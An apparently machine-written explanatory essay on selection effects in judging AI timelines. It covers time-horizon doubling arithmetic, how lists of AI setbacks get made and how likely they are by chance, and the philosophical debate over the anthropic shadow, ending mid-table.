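# Selection effects in inferring AI timelines from observed events

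## What it means for an event to change AI timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. Forecasters revise their timelines after events such as a chip shortage, a ban on chip exports, a new training method, or a company's decision to shelve a model. Journalists and officials make looser claims that some event brought advanced AI nearer or pushed it back. All these judgments start from events that somebody noticed, which are not a fair sample of the events that happen. Statisticians have long studied this problem in polls, medicine and finance. Philosophers have added the case of events so destructive that nobody would be left to notice them.

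A timeline has to name its milestone, because two people who agree about how AI will progress can still quote dates years apart if one means coding and the other means all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, which means he thought it as likely to arrive before then as after. Seven months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

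### Causing a change and revealing one

An event here is anything with a date that might affect AI progress or give a forecaster evidence about it. These two effects are easy to confuse. An export ban affects when advanced AI arrives by keeping chips from people who would have used them. A piece of news can give a forecaster good reason to revise their estimate of that date without changing the date itself.

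The largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues' November forecast was a report in which METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The report was news about AI progress and did not speed it up. If METR was right, the acceleration was under way before anyone published a number for it. Many events both speed up progress and provide news about it. For example, a new training method improves the next model, and it also shows that there was an improvement to find, which is some reason to expect more of them.

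Claiming that an event changed AI progress means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the event. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers estimate it. Epidemiologists often use an interrupted time series. They measure one quantity repeatedly, fit its trend up to the date of an intervention, and extend that trend past the date. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* illustrates the method with a smoking ban. The extended trend shows the rate of hospital admissions for acute coronary events expected without the ban, and the actual rate was lower in most months after the ban.

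Extending the old trend line to estimate what would have happened without an event is less reliable for AI, because the trend already includes the effects of many earlier discoveries. Suppose a laboratory publishes a new training method and progress stays on trend. Compared with the extended line, the method had no effect. That may be correct, since a rival might have found the same method a month later. But the older methods may have been yielding smaller gains, so that progress would have slowed without the new one, in which case it mattered a good deal. The measured progress is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

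### How evidence reaches the observer

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when what the evidence shows affects whether anyone gathers or notices it. Survivorship bias is a familiar kind. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of hedge funds that truthfully advertise how they beat the market. Managers quietly close the funds that lag and keep opening new ones, so the funds still on sale have good records. Suppose 1,000 funds have managers with no skill, and each fund beats the market in any given year with probability one half. After five years, about 31 of them will have beaten it every year. An investor who sees only those funds' brochures learns nothing about skill, even though their perfect records are true.

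An observation selection effect arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* compares it with ordinary selection effects. A fishing net, a mail survey and an archive of trading records each sample only part of what exists. Whatever they capture must also pass a second filter, because somebody has to exist to have the data. An investor who suspects survivorship bias can look up the closed funds, but no records exist of worlds without observers. Philosophers still dispute whether the catastrophes missing from our own history, the so-called anthropic shadow, should make us think the world is more dangerous than it looks.

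Bayes' rule shows where a selection effect gets into the reasoning. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and some evidence $E$, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The left side is the odds after the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's odds.

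People usually go wrong in specifying $E$, which has to include how the news reached them. "A laboratory produced a striking result" and "I heard that some laboratory produced a striking result" are different pieces of evidence, and their likelihood ratios can differ greatly.

For example, let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that AI progress has sped up and $H_2$ the hypothesis that it has not. Suppose that in any month a given laboratory produces a striking result with probability 0.6 under $H_1$ and 0.3 under $H_2$. If a forecaster picks one laboratory in advance and sees it produce such a result the following month, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of $H_1$, so if she began at even odds, she should now be at 2 to 1 in favor of $H_1$.

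Now suppose she relies on a newsletter instead. Its editor watches ten laboratories, which succeed or fail independently, and publishes one striking result each month if there is one. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is $1 - 0.4^{10}$, or about 0.9999, under $H_1$, and $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 0.972, under $H_2$. The ratio is 1.03, so even if she reads exactly the same story as before, it gives her almost no evidence for $H_1$ over $H_2$.

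She can recover the information if she can find out about the laboratories that had nothing to report. Six successes out of ten would favour a speed-up by about 7 to 1, while three out of ten would count against a speed-up by about 6 to 1. The editor would have had a striking result to print in both months.

### Jumps and changes of pace

An event that really does affect AI progress can do so in two ways, and they have very different consequences for the date. A level shift is a one-off jump or drop in capability after which the old pace resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the pace itself. The regression model in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* has a separate term for each:

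$$E(Y_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - t^*) X_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the measurement at time $t$, and $t^*$ is the date of the event. $X_t$ equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_1$ is the slope before the event, $\beta_2$ is the shift in level, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. Setting $X_t$ to 0 throughout gives the counterfactual.

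The two effects can have opposite signs. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* examines the share of children with anemia from 2006 to 2024, with a break in 2017. At the break, the share dropped 4.43 percentage points below the earlier trend, but the trend then changed from a fall of 0.09 points a year to a rise of 0.35. The improvement therefore shrank by 0.44 points a year, to 1.35 points by 2024. Moving the break to 2016 or 2018 eliminates even that improvement, putting anemia in 2024 above the level projected from the earlier trend.

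For AI it is convenient to count capability in doublings. If $D$ doublings remain before a milestone and $g$ of them occur each year, the wait is $D/g$ years. A one-off gain of $k$ doublings leaves $D - k$ still to go, so it saves $k/g$ years. That saving is the same whether the milestone is near or far (provided the jump does not overshoot it). A new pace $g'$ makes the wait $D/g'$, which saves

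$$D\left(\frac{1}{g} - \frac{1}{g'}\right)$$

years, and this grows with the distance left to cover. Many real events probably fall in between, with a pace that changes for a while and then reverts. If progress runs at $g'$ for $T$ years and then returns to $g$, the gain is $(g' - g)T$ doublings, and from then on the episode counts as a level shift of that size.

### A worked example with the time horizon

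The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from a second or so to many hours of work, mostly in software. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

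In this formula, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the model's time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes.

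METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an AI usually finishes the task several times faster than the person did. The human times are those of capable people without background in the task, such as a new hire or a freelancer. The success rate of "half the time" is also an average over rather uneven results. GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

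Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Whether the pace truly changed between the two measurements is a separate statistical question, but the two doubling times can serve as a slow pace and a fast one for the arithmetic.

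If the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, getting there from 27 hours takes $\log_2(2000/27) \approx 6.2$ doublings.

| What happens | Wait in months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 7 months throughout | 43 | – |
| One extra doubling at once, then every 7 months | 36 | 7 |
| One doubling every 3.6 months for a year, then every 7 months | 32 | 11 |
| One doubling every 3.6 months throughout | 22 | 21 |

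A model that doubled the record overnight would make headlines, but it would bring the target forward by only one doubling time. To match the lasting change of pace, a one-off jump would have to be worth about three doublings, from 27 hours to roughly 220. With fewer than about two doublings left before the target, however, one extra doubling saves more time than the faster pace does.

The 2,000 hours are only an illustration. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider it unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. A target ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take about 23 months at the slow pace and 12 at the fast one. Forecasters also change their targets. When Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts in April 2026, they shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, in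 Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The release of that model therefore shortened his timeline partly by changing his target. In the simple arithmetic (their own model is more elaborate), the change of target removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

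The starting point is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift equals 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months of progress, depending on the doubling time.

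A more basic worry is that $D/g$ treats every doubling as equally hard. Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, with a noticeable kink for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Nobody yet has the data to tell whether there is a similar kink between 27 and 2,000 hours. If there is, the waits in the table are wrong by an unknown amount.

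### The order of the checks

A claim that an event changed AI timelines can fail at several points, and checking them in order saves effort. The first check is how people came to notice the event. If they would have heard some such story in any case, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and there may be nothing to explain. If the claim relies on disasters that did not happen, or only nearly happened, the next check is whether our own survival has biased the record. The next is whether measurements show that the pace changed at all, and whether the change was a jump or a new slope. Only a change that appears in the measurements needs a cause, and finding the cause means comparing the event with other possible causes against a counterfactual. How far to move the forecast comes last, because it depends on the size of the effect, how long it lasts and how strongly the evidence supports it.

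## Check how the events came to be noticed

In April 2021 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had argued early that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models, commented on an apparent slowdown in the field. AI seemed to him to be held up by one supply disruption after another: demand from cryptocurrency miners, failures at Intel's chip factories, and the coronavirus. "A more paranoid man than myself would start musing about anthropic shadows", he added. *Are coincidences clues about missed disasters?* (Harlan, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, took the joke seriously. If AI had already caused a catastrophe in most worlds like ours, the survivors might live in a world where odd events kept getting in AI's way. Harlan ended up mostly unworried, for reasons that depend on a probability puzzle called the Sleeping Beauty problem. But the first thing to check is whether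 AI had an unusual run of bad luck at all.

### The coincidences of 2020 and 2021

Harlan listed five things that had happened "in the past year or so":

- The company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor.
- China released something similar.
- A pandemic hurt the economy and raised demand for consumer electronics, which made chips more expensive.
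- Intel announced major manufacturing problems.
- Bitcoin, Ethereum and other cryptocurrencies reached record prices. This drove up the price of GPUs, the graphics chips that people use for gaming, for mining some cryptocurrencies and for training AI.

The first two are advances in AI. Harlan may have included them to show that a catastrophe could have been close, but they cannot count as bad luck for AI progress. The remaining three are setbacks, the same ones Gwern had named.

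One commenter on the post saw little coincidence in these either. The commenter argued that the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom went together because people buy stores of value in a crisis, and gold had hit a record in the same period. The pandemic also pushed up GPU prices by adding PC gamers. According to AI Impacts, a research group, their number rose from 1.5 billion to 1.75 billion in 2020, probably because people were stuck at home. Street prices for GPUs reached double the recommended price in the cryptocurrency bubble of 2017–18 and four times the recommended price in the bubble of 2021. In BloombergQuint's *Transcript* of an interview about the chip shortage, a presenter called the cryptocurrency and semiconductor stories "interlocked" but did not think cryptocurrency was the main cause of the shortage. So two of the three setbacks were partly the same event.

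Intel's troubles were real, but the commenter pointed out that Intel had never been a major GPU maker. Its main product was the general-purpose processor, which matters much less for training AI and was selling at reasonable prices anyway. Other manufacturers made Nvidia's GPUs, and their factories kept improving.

The most damaging objection is that growth in computing power slowed well over a year before anyone had heard of Covid-19. In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which showed the computing power used in the largest AI training runs growing very quickly. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added estimates for the big experiments since then. Computing power for the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021, so the trend bent at about the time OpenAI published it. The commenter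 argued that hardware could not improve tenfold a year, so continuing the trend required spending far more each year, which the returns did not yet justify.

Gwern's explanation could still be partly right, because a chip shortage could have kept the old trend from resuming. Returning to the trend in 2021 would have taken an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million. *Are we in an AI overhang?* put the chips for GPT-3 at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, and warned that several companies scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply. A laboratory that tried to return to the trend might well have been unable to buy enough chips, although most laboratories would have run out of money before reaching that limit.

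After these corrections, the list contains roughly one setback, a pandemic that affected chip prices in several ways. The pandemic was supposed to explain a slowdown that had already started.

### What AI did in the following years

The shortage was still going on in mid-2022. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, noted that many people had never got hold of an A100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and that five-year-old chips were still in heavy use. Even so, he wrote, "scaling continues; the curves have not bent". Google and DeepMind had by then built several large new models, including PaLM, Chinchilla and Gato. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Kwa and colleagues derived their seven-month doubling time for the time horizon from a trend line that runs straight through this period, from 2019 to 2025. Their data include few models from 2020 to 2022, so they could obscure a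 delay of some months, but not a lasting halt.

The same essay describes a second run of bad luck. Gwern compared the previous two years to dice that kept coming up snake eyes, first Covid-19, then its Delta and Omicron variants, then the war in Ukraine, and said one almost expected monkeypox or an invasion of Taiwan next. His theme in 2021 had been AI's supply chain, but a year later he was writing about misfortune in general. His largest forecasting error was in the other direction. He had predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's popularity had panicked those companies into releasing theirs.

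People reported shortages of AI chips in 2021, 2023 and 2026, so hearing of one in any particular year is weak evidence that the year was unusual. *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break* (Romero, 2023) said that AI progress was slowing down and that the pause could last until 2024. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading laboratories worried they had bought too little computing power, a few months after much of the talk had been about an AI bubble and overspending.

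### How such lists get made

People build these lists from memory and from the news, and both favour striking events. Gwern had himself explained the problem in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*. Ten anecdotes about bad behaviour are informative about a village of 100 people, but they show almost nothing about a world of ten billion, where nearly anything will happen to somebody. Readers can therefore be misled even when every report is accurate. He also argued that the bias gets worse as the world and its media grow. Far more reporters cover the AI industry now than in 2016, so a well-read person would be able to name more setbacks even if setbacks had become no more common.

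People also recognise setbacks sooner than windfalls. A factory failure or an export ban is announced on a particular date, while good news for AI often seems unimportant at first. By Gwern's account, the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing", and it took half a year for researchers to start claiming they had predicted it all along. He also recalls diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, appearing unexpectedly in June 2020 and becoming the dominant method. That was a large piece of luck in the period Harlan was examining, but it is not on the list. Someone making the list in 2021 could hardly have known to include it.

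The events were also bound to fit their category, because it was chosen to describe them. Nobody in 2019 was keeping a tally of "supply disruptions that slow AI". Gwern's comment grouped a currency boom, an engineering failure and a virus under that heading after all three had happened. If the news had been different, the heading could have been "governments turn against AI" or "investors lose patience", and the coincidence would have felt just as strong.

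The time window is just as flexible. As of July 2021, "the past year or so" could include GPT-3, which was thirteen months old, and the start of the pandemic, which was older, though a strict twelve months would have excluded both.

### How often a bad year happens by chance

Some invented numbers show how much these choices matter. Suppose notable setbacks to AI arrive independently at an average rate of two a year. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random at a steady rate, and the chance of five or more is

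$$P(N \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 0.053$$

That is about one year in nineteen, and anyone living through such a year would probably suspect a cause. But people do not choose a year in advance and then check it. They go about their business until a bad year comes along, and then remark on it. What matters is how likely at least one such year is over the whole period in which somebody would have made the remark. For ten years this is

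$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

Calendar years are still too strict, because five setbacks between one July and the next would alarm people just as much. Understanding Uncertainty's *When is a 'cluster' a real cluster?* explains an approximation for sliding windows that the statistician Joseph Naus published in 1982. Let $Q_L$ be the probability that no window reaches the threshold number of events, in a period as long as $L$ windows laid end to end. Exact formulas exist for $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, and each further window multiplies the result by about the same factor, $r = Q_3/Q_2$:

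$$Q_L \approx Q_2\, r^{L-2}$$

With two setbacks a year and a threshold of five, $Q_2$ is 0.823 and $Q_3$ is 0.720. Over ten years, the probability of never having five setbacks within twelve months is $0.823 \times (0.720/0.823)^8$, or 0.28, so the chance of at least one such cluster is 72%.

All this assumes that setbacks are independent, and those on the 2021 list plainly were not. Setbacks might instead come in pairs, as when a pandemic raises chip prices and also sets off a speculative boom. With one pair a year on average, the average is still two setbacks a year, but three pairs are enough to make a bad year.

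| Where people look for five or more setbacks | Independent setbacks | Setbacks in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year, chosen in advance | 5% | 8% |
| Any of ten calendar years | 42% | 57% |
| Any twelve months within ten years | 72% | 79% |

Loose categories raise the figures again. If a broader definition of "setback" doubles the rate to four a year, 37% of years will have five or more. If instead there are five separate themes that could each have produced a striking list, and each averages two setbacks a year, the chance that at least one theme has a calendar year with five or more within the decade is 93%.

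Harlan's list had only three setbacks on it. At two a year, about a third of all years have three or more.

In July 2014, three passenger planes crashed within eight days. In *Another tragic cluster* (Significance, 2014), the statistician David Spiegelhalter calculated how surprising this was. Over the previous ten years, 91 commercial flights carrying 18 or more passengers had crashed, an average of 0.2 every eight days. At that rate, the chance of three or more crashes in a particular eight-day period is about 1 in 1,000. But the chance that this happens in at least one of the 456 separate eight-day periods in ten years is 41%, or 59% if the eight days can start at any time. The most likely number of crashes in the worst eight days of a decade is three.

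Some clusters are still surprising after the correction. Six cyclists died in London within two weeks in November 2013. Understanding Uncertainty used sliding windows over eight years to put the chance of such a cluster at about 2%, and classed it as surprising. A probability this low justifies looking for a cause, though it does not identify one.

### How to count

Anyone who suspects a run of setbacks should first write down what counts as a setback, without looking at the events that prompted the suspicion. A workable rule might be "an event that a named trade publication expects to cut the supply of AI chips, or the money to buy them, for at least three months". Intel's problems probably wouldn't count under this rule, and GPT-3 certainly wouldn't. The rule should also set the time window, such as calendar years, and count events with a common cause as one. If the recent events suggested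 the rule, the cleanest test is to apply it to the coming year instead.

The next step is to count windfalls by the same rule in reverse, so that an event counts if it raises the supply of chips or money for three months. Gwern's essay on the media half-seriously proposes something like this for crime reporting, where if a murder gets a headline, a year with 50 fewer murders should get 50 headlines. Counting in both directions guards against growth in coverage, which should inflate both tallies. Suppose that setbacks and windfalls are normally equally common. A year with five setbacks and no windfalls is then quite unusual, since the chance that all five events are setbacks is 1 in 32. A year with five setbacks and four windfalls needs no explanation beyond a lot of news, because nine fair coin tosses give five or more heads half the time. Windfalls take longer to recognise, so the count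 for a recent year needs repeating later.

Applying the rule to earlier years in the same publication gives a rough base rate. Twenty setbacks in ten years suggest two a year, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1. The chance of five or more setbacks in a single year is 5% if the true rate is two, but it is below 1% at the low end of the interval and 20% at the high end. Someone who reports only the 5% is claiming more precision than the record supports.

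The last step is to compare the count with the base rate, using the probability that fits how the question arose. A forecaster who named the year in advance can use the probability for that single year, but one who noticed the cluster first needs the probability of such a cluster in any year-long window across the whole period. This is often easier to simulate than to calculate with a formula. StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) describes scattering the 91 plane crashes at random over 3,650 days, recording the worst week, and repeating this 10,000 times, which took a computer seconds. The same few lines of code can handle setbacks that arrive in pairs or a rate that rises over the years.

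Nobody appears to have published a count of AI events that applies one rule to both setbacks and windfalls and includes a base rate from earlier years. Spiegelhalter could do his calculation in an afternoon because a public website lists plane crashes, and a crash is easy to define. AI has no comparable register of events that slowed or hastened its progress, so anyone who wants a base rate has to build it from news archives.

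## Decide whether our survival biases the historical record

Even a careful count of past events leaves out catastrophes that would have left no one to count them, a gap known as the anthropic shadow. Some philosophers and scientists argue that this omission makes historical estimates of risk too low. If they are right, years without an AI catastrophe are no evidence that AI is safe or still too weak to do much harm.

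### The case for a shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the argument its best-known form. They wrote mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from craters and layers of ash. Suppose a giant eruption happens in a given period with probability $P$, and humanity survives such an eruption with probability $Q$. People can be alive at the end of the period in two ways. Either no eruption happened, which has probability $1-P$, or one happened and they lived through it, which has probability $PQ$. Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past with probability

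$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

This is smaller than $P$ whenever eruptions can be fatal. Ćirković and colleagues divide $P$ by it to get an overconfidence factor:

$$\eta = \frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

An example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) concerns eruptions like that of Toba in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Suppose the probability $P$ of such an eruption in a million years is 0.5, and the probability $Q$ that humanity survives one is 0.1. Survivors then find an eruption in their past million years with probability 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, although the true probability is 50%. The overconfidence factor is therefore 5.5. For rarer disasters with the same $Q$ it approaches 10, and as $Q$ falls towards zero it grows without limit. For events that would certainly extinguish humanity, Ćirković and colleagues wrote,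 "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already made a more drastic claim in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not seem to rule out that something sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because Earth may have been lucky. One possible cause was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning.

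They used the date of Earth's formation to avoid relying on its survival. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If sterilisation were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They therefore concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years.

Physicists had defended particle accelerators by arguing that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions in nature, and that the Earth and Moon have survived those for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues rejected that defence because nobody would be around to report it if they had been destroyed.

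### Survival is evidence too

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. The formula assumes $P$ is known and gives what survivors should expect to find in their past. A forecaster instead knows what is in the past and wants to estimate $P$, so she needs all her evidence, including the fact that anybody survived.

Thomas illustrates the problem with a case he calls Supervolcano. A supervolcano has an unknown chance $P$ of erupting before each generation of Earthlings, and life survives each eruption with a known chance $q$. Jack, who belongs to the $n$th generation, learns from the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction $f$ of the generations so far, and that life survived them all. Thomas argues that if $n$ is large, Jack should be confident that $P$ is close to $f$, just as he could confidently estimate a coin's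 chance of landing heads from many tosses.

For example, suppose there has been one eruption in eleven generations, and $q$ is 0.1. Compare the hypothesis that $P$ is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11, the frequency Jack observes.

| Evidence | Probability if $P$ = 1/2 | Probability if $P$ = 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven generations | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
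| One eruption, given that life survived | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| One head in eleven tosses of a coin | 0.0054 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the effect that Ćirković and colleagues described. If eruptions came before half of all generations, survivors would typically find about one eruption in eleven generations, so finding one points towards the higher rate. But at that rate, life would very probably have died out long before the eleventh generation. The first row reflects this, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. Together, the two rows give the same odds as the coin.

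The match is exact for any numbers. The probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ generations, with life surviving all of them, is

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times q^k$$

The last factor does not contain $P$, so it is the same under every hypothesis about $P$ and cancels when we compare them. That leaves the ordinary formula for coin tosses. Ćirković and colleagues wrote the same expression in different notation when they extended their model to a series of disasters, but they did not mention this consequence.

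Thomas compares their mistake to base-rate neglect. A patient who tests negative for a disease should become less worried, but how worried she should be also depends on how likely she was to have it before the test. Similarly, a record with few eruptions should make Jack raise his estimate of $P$, but he should start from the very low estimate he held after learning that life had survived.

In the extreme case, $q = 0$, every eruption is fatal, so Jack can tell that there were no eruptions without looking at any rocks. His being in the $n$th generation is still strong evidence that $P$ is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, as it would be for the chance of heads after a thousand tails. If Jack began by treating every value of $P$ as equally likely, he should now assign probability $1/(n+2)$ to an eruption before the next generation, the same as he would for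 a harmless event that had never happened.

### Dogs, Martians and fishing nets

Many people accept the arithmetic for coins but feel Jack's position must be different, because he could not have found a fatal eruption in his past. Thomas tests this feeling by changing one feature of the case at a time.

In the Barking Dog example, Jacob tosses a coin to estimate its chance of heads. Whenever it lands heads, his dog Gemma barks with probability $1-q$, but she never barks. Jacob has counted the heads, so Gemma's silence gives him no further information about the coin. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent fatal ones. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) used a similar example earlier, in which each catastrophe on a planet might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Inhabitants who still see a blue sky can ignore its colour and count the catastrophes.

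Thomas adds a case called The Martians because no one's existence depends on whether Gemma barks. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies the history of Earth. She would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so their survival is ordinary evidence for her, and she concludes that $P$ is close to $f$. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about eruptions and about each other. They then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas doesn't see how that could be relevant to volcanoes.

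The fishing net, Bostrom's standard picture of a selection effect, supports the shadow only if the size of the holes has nothing to do with the pond. Suppose Sarah's net has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She then learns nothing about smaller fish, just as Jack supposedly learns nothing about fatal eruptions. But if she knows the net was designed to catch every fish in this pond, the big holes are good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Jack is in a similar position, because whether an $n$th generation exists depends on how often volcanoes erupt.

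Thomas makes the same point about a study of ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. If David looked for people aged 100, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about their diet. But if he picked ten people at random in their youth, their all reaching 100 is strong evidence. The cases differ in whether David would have had ten centenarians to study even if the diet were bad. Hedge funds that advertise perfect records are like the centenarians chosen for their age.

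One reply is that survivors should take their own existence for granted, because nobody observes the alternative. The statistician Jonas Moss initially defended this view in the comments on Crisford's post. Crisford answered with a game of Russian roulette played with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If she learns nothing from surviving, she should not care whether she keeps the same gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times, because they have to survive the dangerous gun once. Moss accepted that it looked incoherent to learn by one rule and act by another, but he remained uneasy about treating non-existence as something one might have observed.

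The disagreement also comes up outside the study of catastrophes. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) asks whether the existence of life "should be treated as evidence or simply conditioned on from the beginning", and its main argument requires treating it as evidence. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the same inference applies to observers as to anything else that passes through an uncertain selection process.

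### Two ways to draw an observer

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the group they count themselves as part of. They imagine first drawing a world according to its prior probability, and then drawing a person at random from that world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people treat their existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. They imagine a single random draw from all the people in all the possible worlds, with each person weighted by the probability of their world.

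The two rules lead to very different conclusions in the doomsday argument, which tries to predict how many humans will ever live from how many have lived so far. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put the birth rank of people alive today at about 50 billion. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with equal prior probability. Under SSA, the chance of having any particular early rank is 1,000 times greater if the total is 200 billion, so people should expect humanity to end fairly soon. Under SIA, the larger total starts with a 1,000-fold advantage because it contains more people, and the two factors cancel, leaving the two totals equally likely. The drawback of SIA is that it favors any theory with a huge population before anyone has looked for evidence of the extra people.

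In the simplest case, the anthropic shadow vanishes under both rules, even though they disagree so sharply. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of human extinction in the Cold War was either 99% or 10%, with each equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before the Cold War and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Someone finds that she is living after it.

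A high-risk world survives with probability 0.01, and half the people in a surviving world live after the war. Under SSA, her chance of living after the war was therefore 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, if the risk was high, and 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, if it was low. The odds are 90 to 1 in favor of low risk.

Under SIA, she compares the expected number of people living after the war, which is 10 million if the risk was high and 900 million if it was low, so the odds are again 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. The rules differ only in how much she learns from the date. Safer worlds contain more people, so under SIA she would have given low risk a 65% probability before knowing the date, and she learns less from it. Under both rules she ends with a 1.1% probability that the risk was high, while someone who believed in the full shadow would have left it at 50%.

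### What changes if there are other planets

In the comments on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post that shares Thomas's paper, Trammell worked through a similar case with milder numbers. The chance of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. One observer lives in each year, and the world lasts two years at most. For someone who finds herself in the second year, the probability that the risk was 1/2 is

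$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 9/10} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

under both rules. But the agreement is less robust than it looks. Trammell also calculated a version in which the world might last a third year, and Finnveden replied with a version in which there are two planets that share the same unknown risk. Under SSA both changes weaken the evidence from survival.

| Case | Probability that the risk was 1/2, under SSA | Under SIA |
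|---|---|---|
| One planet, two years | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One planet, up to three years | 0.40 | 0.36 |
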